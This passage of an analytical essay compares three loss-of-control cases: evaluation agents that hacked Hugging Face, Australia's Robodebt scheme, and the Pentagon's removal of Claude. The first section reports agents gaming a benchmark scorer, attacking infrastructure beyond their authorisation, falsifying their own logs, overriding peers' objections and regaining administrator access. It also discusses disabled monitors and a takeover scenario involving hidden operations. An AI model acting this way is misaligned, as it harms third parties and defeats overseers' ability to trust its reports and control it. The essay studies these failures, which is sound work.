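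| 7–8 July | Regained internet access and started a new board | Restarted the evaluations on 7 July |
| 10–13 July | Attacked Hugging Face | Did not notice |
| 19 July | Gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster | Received an alert and began stopping the evaluation the same day |
| 20–21 July | | Connected the agents to the attack, told Hugging Face and made it public |

Hugging Face had announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI got in touch as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected its own data.

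### The attack

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can hack. In each of its 898 tasks, the agent must use a known weakness in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called the flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. About 95 percent of the agents involved in the attack ran on an internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model the public can use.

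Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, which began in earnest on 11 July after one agent found users' login credentials on the public internet. Within two days they ran commands on 41 of the company's servers, gained administrator access to parts of its network and downloaded four private collections of code. According to Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*, Hugging Face found no changes to its public models or software, and the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that seemed to relate to ExploitGym or a similar test.

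Early on 12 July many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same time. Wijk and his colleagues could not establish why. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents the next day.

### What the agents were trying to achieve

Within hours of starting the new board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task, so they already had the test answers that outsiders at first assumed they wanted. But some had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the automated scorer would also check whether they had used the intended weakness. The test's makers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the tasks can't be solved in the intended way.

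The agents therefore looked for ways to fool the scorer. They tried to replace the programs they had to attack, alter their own records and learn how the scoring worked. Hugging Face seemed a likely place to find that information. But OpenAI's version of the test didn't include the check they were trying to fool, so any of them could have got full marks by submitting the flag.

Wijk and colleagues used AI to classify the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The AI labeled 97 as interested in the scorer, 89 in solutions or other agents' attempts, and 21 in helping other agents. Each agent could have several motives, and the researchers had no time to check the classifications carefully. Whether they were interested in the scorer or in solutions, the agents were cheating on a test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) puts more weight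 on the search for solutions, though it also covers the mistaken theory about the scorer.

### What their recorded reasoning shows

The models write out their reasoning before they act, and OpenAI records it. The agents' instructions limited them to the intended weakness, and many wrote that the attack went beyond this. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." In the transcripts they checked for this, Wijk and colleagues found no agent that concluded the attack was part of its task.

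Some agents refused to join the attack, and one described it as "clearly unethical". Others were inconsistent in what they objected to. One agent proposed emailing a dataset's owner to request access, and another vetoed the idea as social engineering, though both were using a hacked computer at the time. OpenAI reports that one agent objected to running unauthorised code, then dropped its objections when another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

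A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none of them did. A model's written reasoning may leave out some of what drives its behaviour, but these passages rule out the most innocent explanation, that the agents had misunderstood their instructions.

Some agents also altered their own records. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent, the log contains a command the agent did not run or a result the command did not produce. All the examples the investigators found were small, obvious tests. The agents reasoned about deceiving the scorer and hardly ever about deceiving people, but people would have to rely on the same records.

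The two reports appear to conflict here. OpenAI says that no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see, while Wijk and colleagues found false entries in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. The reports may be describing different logs, but the published evidence does not show whether they are.

### How independent was the investigation?

The outside researchers agreed to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits, because they kept finding gaps in the data. On the first two visits they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. OpenAI later estimated that these covered about 30 percent of the relevant activity, and on the third visit it increased the total to about 1,300. To test whether this set was complete, the researchers used AI to trace 100 random messages. It found the exact action that sent 93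 of them and a likely sender for six more. The researchers discovered the successful tampering only on the third visit, so the two-day investigation they first planned would have missed it.

The agreement with OpenAI limited the researchers to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and almost everything they read dated from 7 July or later. It also limited them to seven questions, mostly about the models and their behaviour. They could not assess the safeguards, OpenAI's response or how training had produced the behaviour. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report and allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. The researchers say that none of the redactions mattered to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise.

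Most transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so GPT-5.6 Sol did much of the analysis, even though copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. It made errors that the researchers did not catch for some time. One summary did not make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. The researchers saw no sign that the model had lied to them, but were not confident that they would have noticed. *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI* (Perrigo, 2026) describes the paradox that investigating powerful AI may require relying on it.

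The researchers took no payment, but they accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. They also disclosed that they knew their report might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions.

OpenAI had been under pressure to explain itself. In July the head of Hugging Face, Clement Delangue, asked it for "radical transparency", according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. But Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* points out that no law required OpenAI to publish so much detail, and that it let the researchers in voluntarily.

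The arrangement gave the public an outside check on the agents' behaviour but not on the decisions of OpenAI's staff. The main source on those decisions is OpenAI, which hired the security company CrowdStrike to help validate its key findings. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, the blogger thezvi (2026) found that OpenAI's report contained little reflection on how the company made decisions or on its safety culture. There is therefore less evidence for a systemic reading of the case, whether or not that reading is correct.

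### The case as the agent-centred account sees it

The incident fits several steps of Carlsmith's argument. The agents were capable, made plans over several days and pursued a goal that OpenAI did not intend. They also collected resources useful for almost any purpose, as instrumental convergence predicts. Of the 100 agents whose motives the researchers classified, 66 showed a broad interest in gaining credentials or shared infrastructure.

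The agents' coordination is the newest part of the evidence. One agent acted as an organiser and sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Agents divided up the work, agreed on signals for pausing or vetoing a plan, and handed over their notes when they were running out of time. Some ran experiments that would probably ruin their own chances of passing but give the others information. However, the agents did not act as a single well-organised mind. They overwrote one another's files and ignored requests to stop, and one gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan before going ahead.

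Developers often test one agent at a time, so their safety tests can miss how agents influence each other. An agent that would have given up alone could find credentials, methods and encouragement on a shared board. Of the agents that had been using the board for at least four hours when the attack started, over 90 percent soon joined in.

OpenAI traces the behaviour partly to training. It found cases in which the research model had cheated and been rewarded, and attempts to probe forbidden parts of the system became more common over one training run. OpenAI also thinks the agents' collaboration came from training that rewarded them for working together using a tool provided for this.

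### The case as the systemic account sees it

One team at OpenAI had seen the messages in May, and the on-call staff knew about the board on 27 June, both before the attack. Yet OpenAI says that the leaders who handled the service failure in early July did not know that the board existed or how significant the communication was. They treated the problem as a security flaw, fixed it and let the evaluations resume.

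OpenAI had also turned off safeguards that protect its public products, because it wanted to measure everything the models could do. It had monitors that read models' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but did not run them on these evaluations. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate may be optimistic, since OpenAI improved the monitors after learning what to look for.

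Some critics think these failures are the main problem. In AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, blames the company for neglecting "very basic engineering practices". She argues that OpenAI avoids responsibility and makes its products seem powerful by presenting the models as autonomous. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, Haldar likewise considers the incident more of a systems problem than an alignment problem.

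But carelessness alone doesn't support the systemic account, which requires investment, dependence or competition to hinder a correction. A company can start running a monitor it forgot to use without losing much to its rivals. The neglect would support the systemic account if staff had skipped precautions because they felt they had to move fast. There are hints of this. OpenAI restarted the evaluations the day after rebuilding the service, and it says that strengthening security after the incident caused "significant cost and delays to frontier research". Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, said that no lab had a robust solution and that a coordinated slowdown would give everyone more time. But staff who thought they had fixed an ordinary security flaw would have restarted quickly even without competitors.

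| Possible cause | What the reports document | What is still an inference |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible tasks | OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board were among these | That agents would have stopped if they had a safe way to report a broken task |
| Training | Rewards for some cheating, and more probing of forbidden systems over time | How much of the behaviour in July this explains |
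| Influence between agents | Assignments, shared methods, and objections that an agent dropped after a message from another | That most of the agents would have stayed within bounds alone |
| Missed warnings | Staff saw the board in May and June, and evaluations resumed on 7 July | That better-informed leaders would have kept them closed |
| Reduced safeguards | OpenAI left its usual protections and monitors off | That they would have prevented or caught the attack |
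| Pressure for speed | No direct evidence | That it affected the decisions to continue and restart |

### Applying the two questions

OpenAI would not have lost control if the agents had done exactly what it asked. They would have tried to exploit the intended weakness, failed on the impossible tasks and stopped. The security flaws would still have existed, but the agents would not have used them. Training had sometimes rewarded cheating, but that does not change the answer, because OpenAI never meant to ask for it. The answer to question (a) is therefore no, which makes the cause agent-centred.

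Question (b) is whether those in charge would have corrected course without rivals, sunk investment or dependent users. The answer depends on the date. On 27 June and 7 July, staff knew something was wrong and carried on. An organisation under less pressure might have waited, but nobody outside OpenAI has enough evidence to say. Between 8 and 19 July, the question hardly applies because the people in charge did not know anything needed correcting.

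After that, competition did not prevent OpenAI from correcting the problem. OpenAI began stopping the evaluation about five and a half hours after the alert on 19 July. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model, and it later paused some of the training of models it planned to release. However, the research model was easy to give up because only a small number of OpenAI's own researchers used it, so turning it off did not disrupt a hospital, a bank or any paying customer.

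### Could the loss of control have lasted?

80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* presents the incident as evidence that people are losing control of AI agents. OpenAI had certainly lost control during those days in July, because its control loop failed at the first stage, sensing. Hugging Face ended the attack on its systems by shutting the agents out on 13 July. OpenAI did not step in until 19 July, but it was then able to stop the agents that were still running. The reports contain little sign that agents tried to keep themselves running. Some ended their own runs early to help the others, and a few decided to wait when Hugging Face revoked their access.

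OpenAI erased the first message board, but agents built another the day after the evaluations resumed. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. Stopping one group of agents may therefore not be enough if later agents can continue their work.

The least-understood period is from 13 to 19 July, when agents were breaking into OpenAI's own systems. METR's investigation did not cover this period, and OpenAI's account of it is brief. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted in Platformer, argues that the public evidence does not rule out that agents set up hidden copies of themselves inside the company, though he doubts they did. OpenAI says it removed the footholds it knew of and began fully rebuilding the compromised cluster.

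Cotra's assessment is much more alarming. She wrote after the investigation that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She compared it with the cheating that developers had seen six months earlier, when single agents edited a test or looked up an answer. She argued that another jump of the same size in scale, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness could motivate agents to maintain a secret operation inside an AI company. She expected models to be capable of this within six months, by about the end of February 2027. The agents could then weaken the company's monitoring and recruit newer, more capable models.

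The percentage is an impression, since there is no scale for measuring how close a takeover is. Her forecast also requires a change in what the agents try to do. The July agents left tens of thousands of messages where OpenAI could find them, and seldom reasoned about hiding from people. But a technique for deceiving an automated scorer can also mislead a human reader, so the change might not need to be large.

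Several critics object to the language commentators used. Patel called the groups of agents "civilisations", and the mathematician Ann Dooms criticised the word as anthropomorphic in an article published by VUB, her university in Brussels. Semafor's *OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack reveals questions about AI predictability* (2026) suggests that the messages looked eerily human because these models communicate in English. This is a good reason not to read loyalty or excitement into them. The break-in is still serious, because the evidence for that comes from what happened on Hugging Face's servers, not from the messages.

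The last steps in Cotra's scenario depend on people as much as on the agents. The company hands over more and more of its work to them, including the development of new models, and governments and armed forces come to rely on the results. In July 2026 OpenAI could stop the agents as soon as it found them, but the company in Cotra's scenario might find them and be unable to manage without them.

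## Robodebt: control lost through software that did as it was told

In the attack on Hugging Face, AI agents went beyond their instructions, and OpenAI began stopping them within hours of noticing. The software in Robodebt, an Australian scheme for recovering overpaid welfare benefits, instead calculated debts as officials had specified. The method was unlawful, but the government used it from July 2015 to November 2019. According to the Federal Court judgment *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), the government wrongly demanded at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

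### What the scheme automated

Australian benefits depend on how much a person earns each fortnight. The Department of Social Services was responsible for the law, while the Department of Human Services made the payments and looked for overpayments. Human Services had long compared the income people declared with what their employers reported to the tax office. Its compliance officers investigated about 20,000 of the largest discrepancies a year. They checked the file, spoke to the recipient and, if necessary, asked the employer for details.

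A royal commission, the most powerful kind of public inquiry in Australia, reported on the scheme in July 2023. According to its overview, reproduced in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), Human Services planned to review 866,857 discrepancies from three past financial years, mostly online and with as few staff as possible. It wrote to each recipient asking them to explain the discrepancy on a website. If they didn't reply or couldn't explain it, the software spread the employer's figure evenly over the period of employment, which was often the whole year, and calculated a debt from the result. From September 2016 the department sent 20,000 letters a week, which matched the number of cases its officers had once investigated in a year.

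### The averaging error

The following example uses simplified rates. Suppose someone has no income for 13 fortnights and lives on benefits, then finds a job and earns A$26,000 over the next 13. They declare everything correctly and owe nothing. But if the employer reports only the total for the year, averaging assigns A$1,000 to every fortnight, including those when the person was out of work. If benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight, the software calculates an overpayment of

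0.50 × (1,000 − 100) = A$450 a fortnight, and 450 × 13 = A$5,850 in total.

The scheme could also add a 10 percent penalty, which would bring the demand to A$6,435.

Suppose someone else earned A$1,000 in every fortnight of the year, but claimed full benefits for the first 13 and declared no earnings. This person really was overpaid A$5,850. Both people earned A$26,000, so software that uses only the annual figure can't tell them apart, and someone has to check their payslips.

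Human Services had evidence of the problem before the scheme began. In 2014 it compared averaged debts with debts that staff had calculated by hand, and the two amounts differed in just over 95 percent of cases, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). Some of the people in those cases would still have owed something, but the department could not know how much without calculating each debt by hand, which it wanted to avoid.

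### Who could no longer check a decision

Recipients now had to disprove debts up to five years old, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Some of their employers had gone out of business. Staff left the compliance division's phone number off the letters so that people would respond online. Many former recipients had moved and never saw a letter. Others logged in and confirmed the annual figure, which was correct, but were not warned that the software would average it. The debt notices didn't explain the calculation, so people could not find the mistake. By 27 January 2017, the online system had produced averaged debts for 99,404 people, 76 percent of those it had dealt with.

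Compliance officers could often see that a debt was wrong, but they had lost much of their power to correct it, which is the last part of the control loop. Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* includes a whistleblower's complaint that staff were "not allowed to check the results of the automated system" against evidence that recipients or employers had already provided.

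### Why the government carried on

In late 2014, lawyers at Social Services warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law. In February 2015 Scott Morrison, then minister for social services and later prime minister, was briefed that the scheme would need new legislation. The proposal that went to Cabinet a few weeks later did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the department's method of calculating overpayments would not change. Cabinet approved it. The May 2015 budget included expected savings of A$1.7 billion over five years from a package of measures, mostly from Robodebt.

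These savings were hard to give up because they came from removing the checks. If officers had gone back to asking employers for payslips, the department would have needed far more staff and would have found less debt. A trial in 2015 showed that about 60 percent of people did not respond, so most debts would probably be based on averaging. Officials drafted a brief on the results for the head of the department but never sent it. In December 2016 the government announced an expanded set of measures, whose savings contributed significantly to its plan for a balanced budget. The Commission concluded that the focus on promised savings meant it was "never an option to stop".

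Over the next two years, the departments found a way to deal with each warning while keeping the method.

| Warning | Response |
|---|---|
| From December 2016, newspapers and the Australian Council of Social Service describe false debts | Ministers defend the scheme in the media; Human Services adds a manual step and suspends averaging in some cases until August 2017 |
| In early 2017 the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, asks whether averaging is lawful | Social Services withholds its 2014 legal advice, then hands it over with a false explanation |
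| In March 2017 a tribunal decides that averaging is unlawful | Human Services does not appeal, but goes on averaging other people's incomes |
| In August 2018 an outside law firm advises, in a draft, that the method is not permissible | Social Services pays the firm but never asks for a final version |
| In February 2019 a recipient, Madeleine Masterton, sues | Human Services recalculates her debt as nil, hoping to end the case before a ruling |

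The tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, so one person's successful challenge did little to help others. The Ombudsman's report of April 2017 helped keep the scheme going, because ministers cited it as proof that averaging was lawful. By July 2017 the minister for human services, Alan Tudge, knew that at least two people had died by suicide and that their families considered the scheme a factor, but he did not order a full review.

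The scheme was also losing money. The website worked so badly that Human Services had to bring in large numbers of temporary staff. AAP's *Robodebt royal commission report to be handed down* puts the final savings at A$406 million, against a planned A$4.7 billion, and the cost at A$971 million, a net loss of about A$565 million. Spending more on a programme that loses money is one sign of momentum rather than ordinary demand. Senior officials measured success by the number of reviews and the reported savings. This looks like Winner's reverse adaptation, because the law was meant to match benefits to need in each fortnight, but the department adopted a goal that annual tax data could serve.

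### How litigants ended it

Journalists publicised the problem within months, but that alone did not stop it. Masterton and another recipient, Deanna Amato, had more effect by challenging their debts in the Federal Court, which could reject the method itself and not just a single debt. In March 2019 the government's lawyers advised that Masterton's averaged income could not establish a debt, and suggested asking the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior legal advisers. Human Services took five months to send the request. In an opinion received on 24 September, the Solicitor-General agreed that averaging could not prove a debt without evidence of a steady income. The minister did not learn of the opinion until 29 October.

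On 19 November 2019 the government announced that it would stop raising debts solely from averaged income, and recipients began a class action the same day. The government then settled with Amato, and the court declared that averaged income could not prove a debt. In May 2020 the government promised to refund or cancel the debts, and it closed the scheme on 30 June.

In June 2021 a judge approved a settlement of the class action worth about A$112 million. The New Daily's *‘Shameful chapter’* (2021) reports that he was not convinced the government had known from the start that the scheme was unlawful, and that he thought a "stuff-up" was usually a better explanation than a conspiracy. The Royal Commission later released thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen. Two members of the class action used them to challenge the settlement, and on 23 June 2026 Justice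 Beach approved a new one worth up to A$548.5 million, including A$475 million in compensation.

About 125,000 people will share the compensation, according to AAP's *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*. That is at most about A$3,500 each on average, after A$35 million goes to the company that funded the challenge. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, updated in October 2026, fixed payments are expected by March 2027 and individually assessed claims from mid-2028, so some people will have waited more than ten years.

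### Applying the two questions

The answer to question (a) is yes, because the software averaged incomes as officials intended. It also had ordinary faults, such as deleting income people had declared or counting one job twice, but fixing these would not have stopped the false debts.

Ministers, however, could have ended the scheme at any time, and eventually did so with an announcement. But recipients lost control over part of their income, and Parliament lost control over how the department applied its law. Most Cabinet members did not know about the method Cabinet had approved. This loss of control was much narrower than the ones people fear from AI.

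Question (b) is harder. Human Services had no competitor, and no hospital or business would have suffered if it had switched the software off. It could still review cases by hand. The obstacles were the money already counted in the budget and the reputations of the people who had defended the scheme. Stopping also became more expensive with every debt, because the government would have more to refund.

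The strongest evidence that these commitments mattered is that people who had no part in starting the scheme kept defending it. Four people served as minister for human services while it ran. Renée Leon, who became head of the department after the scheme was designed and launched, told the Ombudsman in March 2019 that the legal position was "not uncertain", relying on assurances from the department's chief lawyer. But some of the people who started the scheme still held senior posts. By 2019 Morrison was prime minister, and Kathryn Campbell, who had headed Human Services at the launch, was running Social Services. Officials who had broken the law would also have had reason to hide it even without a budget target. The answer to (b) is probably yes, but it is less certain than the answer to (a).

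### Does the systemic account excuse the officials?

Many people would object that Robodebt continued because particular officials lied, and that blaming momentum excuses them. The National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) investigated six people referred by the Royal Commission. Its *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*, published in March 2026, finds that two of them engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a senior manager at Human Services, intentionally misled Social Services officials in 2015 during work on the Cabinet proposal. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The NACC referred neither of them to prosecutors because too little of the evidence was admissible in a criminal trial.

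Other staff under similar pressure behaved differently, so the pressure did not make dishonesty unavoidable. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, took her concerns to her managers in 2016 and to the head of the department in January 2017. Kristin Lumley, at Social Services, sought outside legal advice and kept asking what had happened to it.

Systemic explanations can also protect senior people. The NACC cleared Morrison of corruption and, according to SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt*, attributed his failure to notice misleading advice to shortcomings in the departments. The Royal Commission, however, found that he had allowed Cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why the need for legislation had disappeared. These findings are compatible, because a minister can fail in his duty without being corrupt. But an account of only the departments'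 failings would omit the written warning that Morrison had received.

The best reply is that explaining a choice does not excuse it, and that the importance of individual choices changed over time. In 2015 an honest proposal to Cabinet might have ended the scheme before it began. By 2018 the scheme could continue without a new lie, because one official only had to leave a draft legal opinion unfinished and then change jobs. The systemic account explains this better than the corruption findings do. It also extends responsibility to the people who set the savings targets and made bad news unwelcome. An inquiry should therefore establish who made each decision and what they would have lost by deciding otherwise. The objection refutes the claim that Robodebt was inevitable, but the systemic account doesn't depend on that claim.

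### What carries over to AI

Robodebt was simple software that divided a person's income by the number of fortnights and applied fixed rules to the result. It could not learn, plan or deceive anyone, and an official with a calculator could have checked any case. It therefore provides no evidence about misaligned AI, or about systems too complex to understand. Anyone who knew the method could easily see the flaw, but people hid it.

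The departments' behaviour is more relevant. An agency that automates decisions to save money may promise the savings before it knows how many decisions will be wrong, and each check it restores then creates a budget shortfall. It may also lose the staff most likely to notice errors, just as the software allows one error to affect hundreds of thousands of people. Those people may have little money or influence, and according to the gradual disempowerment argument, most of humanity will end up in the same position.

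More capable AI might have prevented the error by reading payslips, contacting employers and pointing out that an annual total does not show when someone earned the money. But the government had already heard this from its own lawyers and staff, and it could have ignored a warning from an AI system just as easily.

AI could also make such a scheme harder to challenge. Amato's lawyers were able to attack a rule that fits in a sentence. If a trained model had estimated each debt from hundreds of details, a court might have found no single rule to reject, and the department could have argued that a newer version had fixed the problem. Human Services was able to return to manual work, though it had to hire people to do it. A department that had relied on AI for twenty years might have no one left to train new staff.

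### Australian rules on automated decisions

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions. Under this framework, people affected would have a clear way to seek a review, and departments would explain their systems in plain language and publish the rules and algorithms for experts to examine. The commission also proposed a body to monitor and audit such systems.

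Reform has been uneven. The NACC says the government has implemented the recommendations on budget proposals and on cooperation with the Ombudsman. But in March 2026 Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, was still calling for stronger regulation of automated decisions (*NACC’s report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families*, 2026). An amendment to the Privacy Act that Parliament passed in 2024 is due to take effect on 10 December 2026. It will require organisations, including federal agencies, to say in their privacy policies which kinds of significant decisions they make with computer programs that use personal information. It will not require them to publish the rules those programs follow, and it will create no new right of appeal.

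The argument over Robodebt now extends to the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which pays for support for disabled people. In August 2026 Parliament passed a law on the scheme amid a dispute over automation and the role of the data company Palantir. In *Robodebt encore?*, Weisenberger (2026) asks whether the same thing could happen again.

Publishing the rules would have exposed Robodebt quickly, because anyone with a year's payslips could have repeated the calculation. Publishing rules would reveal much less about a trained model, because its developers may be unable to state them. Auditors would need to compare a sample of the model's decisions with cases that experienced staff had worked out by hand. Human Services made this kind of comparison for Robodebt in 2014 and still went ahead with the scheme.

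## The Pentagon's attempt to remove Claude from its systems

On 27 February 2026 President Donald Trump and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the US armed forces to stop using Anthropic's AI model Claude within six months. Robodebt had run for more than four years partly because the people in charge did not want to stop it, but Trump and Hegseth had the authority to remove Claude and badly wanted to succeed. The time it took is therefore a rough measure of how hard it is to withdraw AI from an organisation that relies on it.

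### How Claude entered military networks

The fullest public account is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in one of Anthropic's two lawsuits over the dispute. American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic received a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in March 2025 the Pentagon started using Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through other companies' platforms. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Contractors also built Claude into products they sold to the government.

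Anthropic's terms for military customers were looser than those for the public. They allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the bans on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run weapons by itself, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address. A senior official quoted in Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) replied that both categories had large grey areas, and that the Pentagon could not negotiate each use with a supplier.

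On 24 February Hegseth told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to accept the clause by 5 p.m. on 27 February. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would declare the company a "supply chain risk", which would bar it from defence work, or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The threats contradicted each other, since the first treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second as essential to it. They may have been bargaining tactics, but Hegseth would have had little reason to consider forcing the company to supply Claude if an equally good replacement had been ready.

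### The order and its deadlines

Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products immediately, but gave the Department of Defense and similar agencies six months. Hegseth required Anthropic to keep serving the department during that time. He also barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even outside defence. Government lawyers later admitted that no law allowed him to do this.

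In early March the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, gave military leaders 180 days to remove Claude. Her memo allowed exemptions for critical operations where "no viable alternative exists", according to Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026). Units that wanted an exemption had to submit a plan to reduce the risk. The number of exemptions granted, if any, does not appear to be public.

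The deadline for removing Claude moved twice. Hegseth's six months would have ended on 27 August, and the 180 days in the first memo on 2 September. A second memo from Davies, dated 2 April and obtained by Breaking Defense (2026), restarted the 180 days, so they would end on 29 September. This memo was almost identical to the first, but no longer called Anthropic an unacceptable supply chain risk.

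The department seems to have been struggling to give up Claude, but the second memo may have a simpler explanation. A week earlier, the California court had temporarily blocked the government from enforcing the supply chain label. The department may have routinely reissued the order without the disputed wording and reset the deadline. However, the court had left the department free to change suppliers, so the ruling did not require it to allow more time.

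### How long the replacement took

CBS reported that American forces were still using Claude in the war with Iran after the order (summarised in Ticong, 2026, *Pentagon Used Anthropic’s Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban*). On 17 March Cameron Stanley, who runs the Pentagon's digital and AI office, said that even starting to move those operations to other models would take over a month (Bloomberg Government, 2026, *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*). *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (Tech Times, 2026) reports that the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI in June.

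Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved off Claude by 10 September, 195 days after the order (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He expected to finish by the end of the month. He said the work on Maven, a system Palantir supplies for analysing military data, had moved months earlier. In October Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said that Claude had "already been replaced" with no effect on operations (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*).

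Both men had reasons to make the change sound easy. Sankar's company sells Maven, and Michael had negotiated with Anthropic and then written the memo calling it a security risk. Michael also said that troops preferred OpenAI's ChatGPT and found xAI's Grok much faster, but he gave no test results. One official told Vincent that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes with Claude at home. The official blamed the department's platform, which did not let staff build AI agents or connect the AI to their email, so the comparison is weak evidence about the replacement models.

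Other parts of the government stopped using Claude much faster. The Office of Personnel Management blocked it on the day of Trump's order, and the Treasury removed it within a week. On 20 March, the Marine Corps told Rozouvan and Barton that it would not use Claude in Maven (*US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*). The order and supplier were the same in each case, so the difference in speed probably comes mostly from how deeply each organisation had built Claude into its work and what would happen if that work stopped.

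Scientific American explains why removal can be slow. Staff have to disconnect Claude from each system separately, and a replacement must pass security reviews before it can handle classified material. After months with one model, users have also learned where it tends to go wrong, and they must learn this again for the next. But software changes slowly at the Pentagon anyway. An expert told the magazine that even installing Microsoft Office "takes months and months and months". Replacing an AI model in classified systems in about seven months, during a war, was quick by that standard.

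### What it cost

The total cost of removing Claude does not appear to be public. Removal meant testing other models, rebuilding software and retraining staff, and the $200 million agreement for using Claude does not reflect those costs.

Contractors bore part of this cost. Within days of the order, an investor in defence start-ups said that ten of its companies were replacing Claude in their military work, according to Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*. Trade associations told the California court that the government's actions had thrown "workflows into disarray" and that some members had to re-engineer their products. These companies had an interest in emphasising the damage, but the claim is plausible because a contractor that has built a product around one model may have to retest the whole product with another.

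The evidence therefore counts against strong momentum but does not rule out weaker momentum. The department removed Claude from its main systems roughly a month after its first deadline, at a cost that outsiders can't estimate. If it had kept Claude in those systems for years under repeated exemptions, the systemic account would have much better support.

### Is a supplier that can change its model a security risk?

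The government's case against Anthropic changed during the litigation. In March, Michael warned that the company might alter Claude or switch it off during a military operation. Anthropic replied that it had no way to do so. A model running on the department's systems does not change by itself, and Anthropic cannot access it, shut it down or see what users ask it. The restrictions on surveillance and weapons were only contractual promises that the company had no technical means to enforce.

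The government then argued that the danger lay in the next version. The department needs new models regularly because, as Michael put it, the leading company may change every month. Each new version gives the supplier a chance to add hidden behaviour, which could be hard to find because nobody can read a model's intentions from its internal numbers. A supplier that disagrees with how the armed forces use its product might have a motive to do this. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues more broadly that a supplier's ability to withhold or alter an essential technology creates a risk even if the supplier does not intend sabotage.

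The department and its cloud providers reduce the risk by testing each version before using it. But the government's general point is still serious, because models now often recognise tests, and one with hidden behaviour might pass them.

The Pentagon's argument is much weaker as a case against Anthropic in particular. The government conceded in court that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect, and relied instead on its lack of trust in the company. But a company planning sabotage would more likely have accepted the clause and kept quiet, whereas Anthropic had stated its two limits openly and offered to help the department move to another supplier.

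Using several suppliers, which is the department's new policy, helps with only part of the problem. Suppose that in any year each supplier has a 2 percent chance of withdrawing its model and a 2 percent chance of delivering one that somebody has tampered with. If there are three suppliers and these events are independent, the chance that all three withdraw is

0.02³ = 0.000008, or 1 in 125,000,

but the chance that at least one delivers a tampered model is

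1 − 0.98³ ≈ 0.059, or about 6 percent.

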